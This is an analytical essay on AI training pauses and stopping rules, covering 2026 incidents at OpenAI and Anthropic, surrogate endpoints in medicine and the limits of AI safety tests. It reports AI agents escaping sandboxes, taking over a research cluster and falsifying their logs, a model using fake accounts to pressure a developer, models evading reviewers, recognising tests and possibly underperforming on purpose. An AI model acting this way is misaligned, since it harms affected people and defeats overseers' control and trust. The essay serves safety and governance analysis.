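Anthropic's first pause of the year resembled OpenAI's. In late July the public learned of two incidents involving its models. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test run by Britain's AI Security Institute. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the company then stopped training unreleased models for several weeks. Anthropic said the model had kept believing it was in a simulation after seeing evidence that it was on the live internet.

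Anthropic used the summer to build a system that blocks apparent escape attempts and ends the task. It also cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters. It disclosed the pause only around the start of September, so nobody outside the company could have asked at the time what would end it.

The November delay had a different cause. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first large stage of building a model, in which it learns to predict text from enormous amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that Anthropic had recently decided the next generation of models required better alignment and better protection of the model's weights than it had at the time. Amodei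 said that no safety or security incident, or credible suspicion of one, had caused the delay.

In his explanation, Amodei mentions neither of the two situations in which Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy commits it to a delay, so the company was choosing its own speed. In the same essay, he calls pausing AI development in general "infeasible and undesirable" and argues for slowing down enough to develop it safely.

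Amodei gave an approximate length for the delay but did not publish the standard that Anthropic has to meet. "At least" allows for a longer wait if the security work runs late but doesn't commit the company to one. Some readers of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether anything had stopped. One suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining another model and would have spent these weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that if such a public statement were false, an employee would probably expose it. An auditor with access to the training schedule could quickly determine whether Anthropic had paused any work.

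### How the pauses compare

| Halt | What prompted it | Written rule | Length | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning, July–August | Hugging Face break-in | None cited | Two weeks; largest run held until August 28 | Discretionary |
| Work on Astra below the new security standard, August | Possible Critical capability | Preparedness Framework | Until each piece of work met the standard | Rule-triggered |
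| OpenAI's research run, September 20 | DNS escape | Pause within 30 minutes, if the alert was serious enough | Permanent | Event-triggered, but late |
| OpenAI's frontier training and tool use, September–October | DNS escape | None cited | Four weeks | Discretionary |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor alignment results | An internal bar of unknown form | Permanent | Rule-triggered if the bar came first |
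| Anthropic's training, summer | Two incidents | None cited | Several weeks | Discretionary |
| Anthropic's pretraining, November | A decision to raise standards | None cited | At least six weeks | Discretionary |

OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face break-in was discretionary, even though almost any responsible company would have stopped something. That discretion matters for the next incident because OpenAI could respond to a similar break-in with a two-day halt without breaking any published promise. It could also restart its largest run first and its safety research last, although in August it chose to give safety work priority.

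The 30-minute rule is an encouraging exception. OpenAI wrote it in response to July's accident, and an alert tested it within about a month of its publication. OpenAI still lacks a rule for the larger decision of when to pause its frontier training as a whole, which it did only five days after the DNS escape.

### Real costs, judged by the companies that paid them

The favourable view of these pauses starts from what the companies gave up. OpenAI says that meeting its new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. It also gave up a release and discarded a training run. Amodei notes that leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead. Both companies were also reportedly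 preparing for stock market listings worth a trillion dollars, so falling behind could have cost them a lot of money.

Some of those pauses are weak evidence of a company's commitment to safety. Whatever OpenAI thought about catastrophic risk, it had to repair a research cluster that its agents had taken over, and few businesses would pay for a model that deceives them. Anthropic's November delay is better evidence that a company was willing to sacrifice something, because no accident forced it, but it is also the hardest of the pauses to check.

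In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI for withholding the model but argues that a private company should not decide whether to release a potentially dangerous product. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, told Nolan that the summer's pauses were a good first step. He wanted slowdowns that outsiders could predict and verify, "not just ad hoc decisions".

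Their criticism fits Astra's release closely. Within four weeks, OpenAI chose the safeguards that a Critical model needed, tested them, declared them sufficient and put the model on sale. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigated the July incident, the security company CrowdStrike advised on it, and OpenAI had outside testers try to get past Astra's safeguards. But OpenAI's accounts of the restart and the release mention no outsider whose approval it needed.

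This arrangement can fail even if everyone at the company is sincere. In 2026, OpenAI twice wrongly judged its barriers good enough to resume work. Agents regained internet access on the same day as the July rebuild, and a model found another way out a little over three weeks after the August restart. An outside reviewer might also have missed the gap in the DNS filter, but would not have had its own training run to restart.

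## Capability and behaviour tests as stand-ins for harm

OpenAI released Astra after it passed one set of tests, and withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after it did badly on another. In both decisions, test results stood in for harms that had not happened. Medical researchers use the term "surrogate endpoint" for a stand-in that is easier to measure than the outcome people care about, such as death.

Blood pressure is the standard example of a good surrogate. Ellenberg (1993), in *Surrogate endpoints*, points out that lowering it brings a patient no immediate benefit. But trials had amply shown that lowering it reduces heart attacks and strokes, so the maker of a new blood pressure drug only has to show that the drug lowers blood pressure.

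### What makes a surrogate valid

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a formal definition. A surrogate is valid if a test for a treatment's effect on the surrogate is also a valid test for its effect on the true outcome. Researchers usually check this with four conditions, listed here as they appear in a multiple sclerosis study, *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression*:

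1. The treatment improves the true outcome.
2. The treatment improves the surrogate.
3. The surrogate and the true outcome are correlated.
4. After adjusting for the surrogate, the treatment has no further effect on the true outcome.

People who rely on a surrogate often check the correlation and stop there. The requirement that the treatment have no further effect is much harder to meet. *Informed decision‐making*, a review of methods for evaluating surrogates, gives Prentice's version, which in simplified notation is:

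λ(*t* | *S*, *Z*) = λ(*t* | *S*)

Here λ is the death rate at time *t* among patients still alive, *S* is the history of the surrogate up to that time, and *Z* is the treatment group. If you know a patient's *S*, knowing which treatment she received doesn't help you predict her risk of dying any better.

Suppose 6 percent of heart patients with many irregular beats die within a year, and 3 percent of those with few. In a placebo group of 1,000, 800 patients have many and 200 have few, so about 54 die. In a second group of 1,000, a drug reduces the number with many irregular beats to 200, so about 36 would be expected to die. If 36 do, the surrogate, irregular beats, accounts for the drug's whole benefit. If 80 die despite the same reduction in irregular beats, the drug affects survival in some way that the surrogate does not measure.

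Most drugs have more than one effect, and *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls Prentice's standard very high and probably unrealistic. Checking its conditions also requires a finished trial that measured the true outcome, and by then researchers know whether that treatment works. A validated surrogate is therefore useful only for later treatments that act in a similar way.

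### The arrhythmia trial

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial is the best-known case of a failed surrogate. Many people who survive a heart attack have extra, early heartbeats, and those people are more likely to die suddenly. Drugs could suppress the extra beats, so doctors reasoned that the drugs would prevent sudden deaths. According to NIH, doctors wrote hundreds of thousands of prescriptions on this reasoning, and many thought a trial would be unethical because it seemed obvious that the drugs worked.

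The trial the sceptics wanted began enrolling patients in June 1987. Its investigators first tried the drugs on each patient, and randomly assigned only those whose extra beats a drug had suppressed. By the end of March 1989, they had assigned 1,727 of 2,309 patients. The surrogate had therefore improved, at least at first, in everyone in the main comparison.

The two drugs the trial dropped that April were encainide and flecainide. *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, an editorial from the time, reports that the deaths among patients taking them surprised the board. These are the final counts, after an average of ten months.

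| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes unrelated to the heart | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

Journal Watch (1991) called the difference in total deaths highly significant. That difference amounts to one extra death for about every 21 patients treated. At one year, 95 percent of the placebo patients and 90 percent of those on the drugs were alive, according to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010).

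The doctors were right that extra beats predict sudden death, but they wrongly assumed that the drugs affected survival only through those beats. The drugs also killed people in some other way, which the investigators still could not explain when they published their final results.

Patients on the drugs were also no more likely than those on placebo to faint, need a pacemaker, develop non-fatal heart failure or have another non-fatal heart attack. A board that watched only these less serious events, hoping to catch the danger before anyone died, would have seen no sign of it.

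The third drug, moricizine, stayed in the trial for more than two years longer, until the investigators stopped it in August 1991 because of excess deaths, according to the trial's listing on Veeva. Researchers already knew that the surrogate had failed for the other two drugs, but they still had to count deaths again to learn whether moricizine was harmful.

Other surrogate outcomes have also made harmful treatments look beneficial. *Heterogeneity of surrogate outcome measures used in critical care studies* cites a sepsis drug that brought more patients out of shock within 72 hours but increased the number who died.

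### Tests without outcomes

AI safety frameworks rely on a similar substitution, using a model's capability as a proxy for the risk it poses, as Pistillo (2025) observes in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*. To validate that proxy in Prentice's way, researchers would need test scores for many models and a count of the catastrophes each had caused. No catastrophes on the scale the frameworks describe have happened, so these data don't exist, and collecting them would require letting many such catastrophes occur.

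Smaller incidents might stand in for major harms instead, and companies reported several in 2026. But the arrhythmia trial is a reason not to assume that minor harms rise with major ones.

Even without outcome data, developers can ask how much would have to happen between what a test detects and the harm itself. For a hydrogen leak, very little would. This table ranks four AI harms by this measure, from least to most.

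| Harm | What developers mainly test | What must still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Whether the model can break into software | The model attacks a real target, and the defenders fail to stop it |
| Biological weapon | What the model knows about biology | Someone obtains materials, succeeds in the laboratory and releases the weapon |
| Loss of control through self-improvement | How much the model speeds up research | Faster research produces systems that people cannot control |
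| Sabotage or escape by a misaligned model | How the model behaves in staged situations | The model behaves differently when it can do real damage |

### Cybersecurity

A cybersecurity test comes closest to the harm because writing a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of a security flaw, is itself the dangerous ability. Astra, for example, broke out of a well-protected browser, as an attacker would.

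The scores still need interpreting. In one ExploitBench task, testers gave Astra a description of a flaw. Astra failed to exploit it, then took over the program using a different published flaw that it recalled. Astra's perfect score is too generous if the test is meant to measure skill at developing new attacks. But the attack would still have been a threat to anyone running software with the second flaw.

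Success in a capability test is close to proof that the model has the ability, but failure proves much less, because the model might succeed with more time or better tools. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra, reported that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but made no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's own experts did see it break through hardened software. People can disagree about which targets count as "hardened", and so about whether Astra belongs at the Critical level, but nobody disputes that breaking into software is relevant to cyberattacks.

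This is also the only one of the four areas where test results can be checked against real events. The Hugging Face break-in showed that skill at a test like ExploitGym can carry over to a real company's computers.

### Biology and the zone of ambiguity

The tests for biological weapons measure abilities much further removed from the harm. A model can answer difficult questions about viruses without being able to help an amateur whose cell cultures keep dying. So when Anthropic's models passed quick biology tests, the company could not tell how dangerous the models were. It calls this position the "zone of ambiguity".

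The laboratory trial that Anthropic supported came closer to measuring the harm, but more powerful models had become available by the time it finished. The findings of such a trial may describe a model that most people have stopped using. The arrhythmia trial did not have this problem, because encainide was the same molecule in 1989 as in 1987 and the findings applied to the drug that doctors were still prescribing.

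That delay matters more when the trial's result is reassuring. If a trial finds that an old model gives an amateur dangerous help, a more capable successor with the same safeguards probably does too, so even a late result can be a reason to stop. But the successor might give dangerous help even if the old model didn't, so a reassuring result may not apply to it.

Safety training can also distort the scores. OpenAI's models refuse some biology questions, which would make them look less knowledgeable than they are. To avoid this, OpenAI counts each refusal as a correct answer, which gives an upper limit on what the model knows. Astra refused more often than earlier models, and some of its danger scores jumped, which OpenAI attributed mostly to the refusals. The method is suitably cautious, but it can raise a model's danger score just because the model refuses more questions.

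When Anthropic was uncertain, it applied the stronger safeguards anyway. It could do this because they turned out to be feasible at a reasonable cost. A company deciding whether to halt training altogether would find it much harder to act on an inconclusive test result.

### The speed of AI research

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, one sign of Critical capability in self-improvement is that AI has made the company's progress five times faster for several months. Critics complain that nobody could measure this. The framework does not define a generation of models, explain how to tell whether two new models are equally large advances, or specify how many months count as several.

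The underlying trends are also hard to measure. One of the best studied is how quickly better algorithms reduce the computing power that pretraining requires. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the requirement halves every 4.5 to 14.3 months. An acceleration is the ratio of a new speed to an old one, so an error in either speed affects the result. Much recent progress has also come from later stages of training, which researchers measure less precisely.

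Anthropic's lower threshold, a doubling of the speed of progress, has already produced the kind of disagreement the critics predict. In November 2026 METR published an investigation of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's estimate as roughly double the earlier rate, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times that rate, which runs from well below Anthropic's threshold to well above it. METR thought AI probably accounted for most of the increase.

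People read this evidence differently. That same week, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's public findings that Anthropic had already met it, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that models from mid-July had crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agreed that catastrophic risk from them was low.

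Outsiders cannot settle the matter because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. Publishing everything might still not have ended the disagreement. METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it.

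In OpenAI's defence, METR's interval suggests that a fivefold threshold is not hopeless. If investigators can establish that the current acceleration is at most about threefold, they could probably tell a fivefold acceleration from a twofold one. They could not tell it from a fourfold one, and the company might argue about that difference for months.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) points to a better way to measure AI progress. The small pilot randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or a newer model, Claude Fable 5, and gave everyone eight hours to make the same program run faster. People using Fable 5 needed only about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Random assignment gives the pilot a comparison group, which most such measurements lack. However, the pilot covers only one task, and a company's overall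 progress also depends on computing power and on choosing the right problems.

### A halt at two months

Some of the critics want to replace OpenAI's threshold with a number that an independent body would measure. They propose a halt when the best model's time horizon reaches two months. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that a model is predicted to have a 50% chance of completing. The model itself is often several times faster than the expert. The critics chose two months because a good researcher, working without AI, might need about that long to write a paper for a leading conference. They concede that the exact figure is arbitrary.

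Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the highest time horizon among public models at 27 hours in November 2026, and its doubling time at about 3.6 months. The date when models would reach the limit depends on how many hours count as a month. At 2,000 working hours a year, one month is 167 hours and two months are 333.

333 ÷ 27 = 12.3

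log₂ 12.3 = 3.63 doublings

3.63 × 3.6 months = 13.1 months

If the trend holds, models will cross the limit in late December 2027. The next table shows how that date changes if the 27-hour figure is wrong by a factor of two, or if we count every hour in the month instead of only working hours.

| Assumption | Crossing date |
|---|---|
| The horizon is 27 hours, and a month has 167 hours | Late December 2027 |
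| The true horizon is 54 hours | Early September 2027 |
| The true horizon is 13.5 hours | Early April 2028 |
| The horizon is 27 hours, and a month has 730 hours | August 2028 |

A twofold error moves the date by one doubling, or 3.6 months, in either direction. METR (2026) put the historical uncertainty at about a factor of two each way, and larger for models near the top of its test's range. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

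*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every version, which would shift the crossing date by no more than about six weeks. But a consistent error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between two people, could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. Researchers therefore know the pace of progress much better than they know models' current horizons, which a stopping rule depends on.

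Equal steps on the scale may not be equally hard, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) fitted a more flexible curve to data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. The AI systems found 30-minute tasks barely harder than two-minute ones. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

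Measuring a two-month horizon would also be slow and expensive. METR usually finds out how long a task takes by paying skilled people to do it, and a single attempt at each of 50 two-month tasks would take more than eight years of work. When a test has few long tasks, each one has a large influence on the result. *How to game the METR plot* found only 14 tasks in the range that mattered most for an earlier version of the test, so getting one or two more right would noticeably raise a model's horizon. It suggested that companies could raise their scores by training on similar tasks. If a high score required a halt, companies would instead have an incentive to keep scores low, and a developer would benefit if its model underperformed on purpose.

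Despite these errors, a crude number that everyone has agreed on may be better than unaided judgement. If the time horizon is wrong by a factor of two, the halt comes a few months early or late. Without a number, Anthropic, METR and Cotra could look at similar evidence in the same week and describe the company's position in three ways. NASA accepted crude cold-weather fuelling limits for much the same reason.

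A margin can also absorb some of the error. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) recommends setting thresholds with adequate margins of safety. If the aim is to stop before the true horizon passes 333 hours, and measurements may be wrong by a factor of two, the rule could require a halt when the measured horizon reaches 167 hours. The true horizon would then be between 83 and 333 hours, so the halt would come in time but could be as much as two doublings, or 7.2 months, too early.

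The arrhythmia trial raises an objection to setting a limit on the time horizon, because the number of extra heartbeats was also a crude measure that everybody agreed on. But doctors used that measure as a reason to go ahead, whereas a limit on the time horizon would only be a reason to stop. If it turned out to be the wrong measure, the result would be delay. The danger is that people start to treat a reading below the limit as evidence of safety, when a model with a horizon of one month could still be dangerous. Challenger's managers made this mistake when the booster's propellant was warm enough but its joints were not.

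### Behaviour in staged situations

Misalignment tests are the furthest from the harm, because the model being tested may be able to recognise them. In OpenAI's honeypot simulation of the July incident, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56 percent of runs and Astra in none. In another test, where an automatic reviewer refused to allow an action, Sol tried to get around the refusal 5.3 percent of the time and Astra never did.

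Astra may have scored zero because it learned to respect restrictions, or because it learned to recognise situations in which it would be caught. Both explanations predict no attempts, so the score is not evidence for one over the other. It is, however, evidence against the possibility that Astra is as reckless as Sol and cannot tell when it is being tested.

Astra seems to notice tests more often than Sol. In simulations of ordinary use, its text expressed suspicion of a test in 9.6 percent of cases, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol. Astra may also have had suspicions that did not appear in its text.

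Some critics said that a drop of half or three-quarters would have reassured them more than a drop to zero, because it would suggest that the test could still catch bad behaviour. Others replied that people determined to worry would have treated any result as bad news. That is a fair warning about motives, but the critics did name a result that would have reassured them, whereas OpenAI named no such result before the test.

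Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs of a test by the AI Security Institute. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models realised they were being evaluated.

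### How many clean tests would be enough

Even if models could not recognise tests, it would take a great many of them to rule out a rare failure. Suppose a model fails each independent trial with probability *p*. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, statisticians set that chance to 5 percent:

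(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which is called the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, the true rate could still be 1 in 100. To show with 95 percent confidence that a model fails less than once in a million times, a developer needs three million trials without a failure. A model that failed once in a million tasks and carried out 100 million tasks a day would still fail about 100 times a day.

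Three million is a possible number for software. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) described a search of about 481 million transcripts, which are records of what a model did. The search found four cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other people's computer systems.

Making the trials resemble real use is much harder. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about 1 in 120 million. But three of the four were in the roughly 141,000 transcripts that Anthropic searched first, which came from cybersecurity tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. That is about 1 in 47,000, more than 2,500 times the overall rate, mainly because the larger search included so many transcripts in which Claude had little opportunity to break into anything. A developer could reach three million clean trials quickly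 by choosing ones in which the model has little opportunity to do harm.

The rule also assumes that trials are independent. The runs that led to the Hugging Face break-in were not independent, because the agents left one another messages. Three million runs might contain only a few thousand distinct situations, and a model that fails in one situation may fail every time that situation comes up.

Someone also has to notice each failure. Anthropic's first search missed the set of transcripts that contained the fourth incident, which had happened in January. If a developer's monitoring catches only half of all failures, three million apparently clean trials show only that the failure rate is below 2 in a million.

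For these reasons, clean results on behaviour tests have so far contributed less to the case for safety than the models' limited abilities have. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that catastrophic harm from misalignment was unlikely. One limitation it listed was that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication but removed nothing. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of alignment training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for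 confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

An argument that a model is safe because its abilities are limited has to be made again for each new model. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about tenfold in a year.

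## Stopping rules that need no measure of harm

A sceptic could take the weakness of AI tests as proof that developers cannot borrow stopping rules from medicine or rocketry at all. The hormone trial's board could count cancers and NASA could measure electric fields, but nobody can count AI catastrophes without living through several. Set out in steps, the sceptic's argument has four premises:

1. A stopping rule needs a trigger that different observers can agree on.
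2. The trigger must be linked to the harm.
3. The link must come from past cases of the harm or from a sound causal model of how it happens.
4. Catastrophic AI risk offers neither.

If all four are true, nobody can write a stopping rule for catastrophic AI risk.

### Testing the premises

Observers must be able to agree that the trigger has occurred, but they can still disagree about how dangerous AI is. The Carnegie Endowment primer counts this among the attractions of if-then commitments. Someone who expects dangerous models next year and someone who never expects them can accept the same commitment, because the doubter expects to pay for little more than some tests. Similarly, observers can usually check network logs to determine whether a program contacted an address outside the company.

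A stopping rule's trigger doesn't have to be linked to the harm if the condition for restarting is. Ports once held arriving ships for forty days because, as Rosenbacke and colleagues put it, checking was slower than sailing. A ship's arrival triggered the wait, although arrival is no sign of plague. The wait was linked to disease because it gave an infection time to show itself. A rule that halts AI development by default also needs no theory of what might go wrong, but its usefulness to developers is limited because someone still has to decide what makes it reasonable to continue.

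A stopping rule can also be linked to harm without past harm or a sound causal model. Thiokol's engineers had neither a past loss nor a way to calculate when a cold joint would fail, so they set their limit at 53°F, the temperature of the coldest launch so far.

A stopping rule can also be based on a partial causal model. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts established by the UN General Assembly, names three conditions that could lead to people losing control of an AI system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. If loss of control requires all three, removing any one of them prevents it. Rocket engineers use the same reasoning when they blow the air out of the space around a hydrogen connection, since a leak can't burn without oxygen.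 A developer who cannot observe a model's goals can still monitor whether its environment would allow it to pursue a misaligned one, and stop if it would.

That reasoning gives no probabilities. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's brief on the Hugging Face incident, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, doesn't estimate how likely severe loss of control is or when it might happen. The reasoning is also less certain than the chemistry, because a capable agent can look for a way out of its environment, whereas hydrogen cannot let the air back in. The panel leaves open whether today's safeguards will work once agents can understand them and plan around them.

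The last premise is half right. No AI catastrophe has happened, and Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reports that the panel warned in July that governments waiting for clear evidence may miss their chance to act. But in 2026 all three of the panel's conditions were present in a real system, without a catastrophe. Small incidents may not show how often large ones will occur, but they can show that a mechanism is real, as the lightning that hit Apollo 12 did.

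People disagree about what failed in the Hugging Face incident. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the panel discusses the break-in mainly as a failure of the model's alignment, when it was a failure of corporate oversight. The panel calls overlooked cybersecurity practices the "default interpretation and immediate lesson", though it considers the agents' goals the graver concern. This dispute matters little for the trigger of a stopping rule, because agents reached the internet from an environment that was meant to be closed, and a company should stop for that whether it blames the network or the model. It matters more for the restart, because someone who blames the network will resume once engineers have repaired it, while someone who blames the training will want a different model first.

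I think the sceptic is right on a narrower but important point. Nobody can write the AI equivalent of an O'Brien-Fleming boundary, with a false alarm rate that statisticians can calculate before the work begins. Rules without a calculable false alarm rate are cruder, and most launch criteria are of this kind.

### Four forms of rule

**Precondition rules** put the burden of proof on whoever wants to proceed. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes legally requiring them for any AI model whose training will use more than some large amount of computing power. The proposal is based on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft. Before training, the company would need a Training Authorization from a regulator. It would have to describe the model and its timetable, estimate how the model's abilities will grow, and let the regulator verify the agreed safety and security measures.

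The company and the regulator would write a Certification Basis while the model trains under monitoring. The regulator lists each requirement for legal release, and the company plans experiments to show that the model meets it. The company runs the experiments after training, and the regulator checks the results. If the results satisfy every requirement, the regulator issues a deployment card, which sets the conditions for legal use and the safeguards the company must maintain.

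AI companies often set conditions for releasing a model. *Certified Safe* adds an approval before training because someone could steal the model, or its developer could start using it internally, before release. If a half-trained model can already do what the company forecast for the end of training, the company does not understand its training run very well. A regulator can discover this from estimates of the model's growing ability, without measuring any danger.

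Permission can also expire. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that every AI agent should have a named owner, a stated purpose and an end date, after which the agent stops unless someone renews it. Otherwise an agent may continue to follow an instruction long after the person who gave it has moved on.

**Missing-evidence rules** treat an inconclusive test as a "no-go". The Shuttle's lightning criteria worked this way, and so does OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts. American drug law once had nearly the opposite default. From 1938, companies had to submit evidence that a new drug was safe, but the drug could go on sale if the FDA did not refuse it within 60 days. Congress extended the limit to 180 days in 1962.

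Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, refused to approve thalidomide because she found the evidence for its safety inadequate. Doctors established only later that the drug caused birth defects. Her refusal protected people from a danger she had not known to look for, which a rule about specific hazards could not have done.

A rule of this kind has to define "inconclusive", or a company can call an ambiguous result a pass. For a measured quantity, a result can simply count as inconclusive when its margin of error includes the limit. Suppose a company must halt when AI has doubled the speed of its research, and must treat an inconclusive estimate as if the limit had been reached. METR's estimate for Anthropic ran from about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, so Anthropic would have to halt even if it was still arguing about whether the true figure was 1.8 or 2.2.

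**Event triggers** require a pause after a single occurrence of a specified kind of event. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, has listed behaviours that would be concerning in an AI system and created a scale for responding to them. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes warning levels from 0, for normal operation, to 5, for a fundamental compromise of control mechanisms.

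OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident describes a similar plan. The company was developing triggers, graded by severity, for attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents or runs, and breaches of other companies' security. Applying these triggers requires someone to see the event, but not to estimate the harm. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that in July the agents falsified their own activity logs, so the record must come from a system the agents cannot edit.

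**Unfinished-check rules** forbid the next step while findings from the last one are unresolved. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that every developer publish two durations for each generation of models. The time to build runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release. The time to check is how long an independent team with full access takes to complete a review whose contents were fixed in advance. They avoid calling this "time to understand" because understanding, unlike a defined review, may have no end.

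Suppose a company builds a new generation of its model every three months, with the first ready in month 3, and one team needs five months to review each. The team finishes its first review five months after that model is ready. It can't start on the second model until then, so it finishes that review seven months after the second model is ready. The delay grows to nine months for the third and eleven for the fourth. When the team signs off the fourth generation, in month 23, the company has already built the seventh.

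Hiring more reviewers would keep the delay at five months, but Rosenbacke and colleagues do not regard any particular ratio of the clocks as safe or unsafe. A good review may take longer than training. They worry about "review debt", the uncertainties, incidents and changes in ability that a company has not adequately assessed in one generation before it trains or releases the next. A company whose reviews take five months and leave nothing serious unresolved has less review debt than one whose reviews take two weeks and leave nine questions open.

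The clocks are therefore a warning, and a separate rule determines when to stop. Each developer would publish in advance what it must complete before its next major step. This could include particular tests, a review of serious incidents, and, for each defined uncertainty, either an answer or an explicit decision to accept it.

### Objections

Preconditions cover only the hazards that someone thought to list. *Certified Safe* recounts how, in 1937, the S.E. Massengill company's control laboratory cleared a liquid form of a common drug for strep infections after it met all the laboratory's conditions for release, which covered flavour, appearance and fragrance. Nobody tested whether it was poisonous. It contained diethylene glycol, a toxic chemical used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died.

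Adding toxicity to the list after the deaths was easy, but an AI developer would prefer to find the missing item beforehand. Missing-evidence rules help somewhat because a demand for broad evidence can catch hazards that nobody named, as the thalidomide case suggests. Unfinished-check rules also help because a reviewer can record something odd without knowing which hazard it belongs to.

A developer could also write easy conditions on purpose. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect companies to game both the clocks and the completion rule as soon as they matter. A company might start the building clock late, have a team that did not understand the system declare its review complete, or define the required checks so narrowly that they leave out whatever is uncertain. They propose recording the building time in stages, keeping the raw logs and publishing every change to the counting rules. These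 measures would make cheating easier to detect but would not strengthen a weak condition. That requires somebody other than the developer to write the conditions, or at least to be able to reject them.

False alarms cost money. Suppose pausing one training run for a day costs $1 million, and a break-in like July's costs $200 million in damage, lawsuits and delay. If the pause would prevent the break-in, it is worth the money as long as more than one alarm in 200 is real. Halting all of the company's training for a month might cost $500 million. Only the chance of something much worse would justify that, because the halt would cost more than the break-in even if the break-in were sure to happen.

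Stopping rules should also account for how often alarms occur. If a hypothetical company carries out 50,000 agent runs a day and its monitor wrongly flags one in 10,000, it will have five false alarms a day. Stopping only the flagged runs would barely affect the work, but stopping every run five times a day would make the work impossible or, more likely, lead staff to switch off the monitor. This example suggests that a rule with a sensitive trigger should start with a small, short stop and escalate only if staff cannot resolve the alarm.

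The hardest objection to answer is that without a theory of alignment, nobody knows which conditions are sufficient. *Certified Safe* names writing a specific and comprehensive list of requirements as one of its main challenges. The aviation process it copies has a strong safety record. When the proposal appeared in 2024, American commercial aviation had had two deaths since 2010, with more than ten million flights a year. But the aviation agency bases its requirements on decades of crash investigations and a mature science of flight, while an AI regulator would have only a few incidents and an incomplete theory.

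A developer without that theory can still identify some necessary conditions for safety. For instance, it should be able to shut down a run and to tell whether the agents in it have reached the internet. Failing either condition is good reason to stop, whatever the correct theory of alignment turns out to be. A run that meets both might still be dangerous, but people may forget this and treat a completed checklist as proof of safety.

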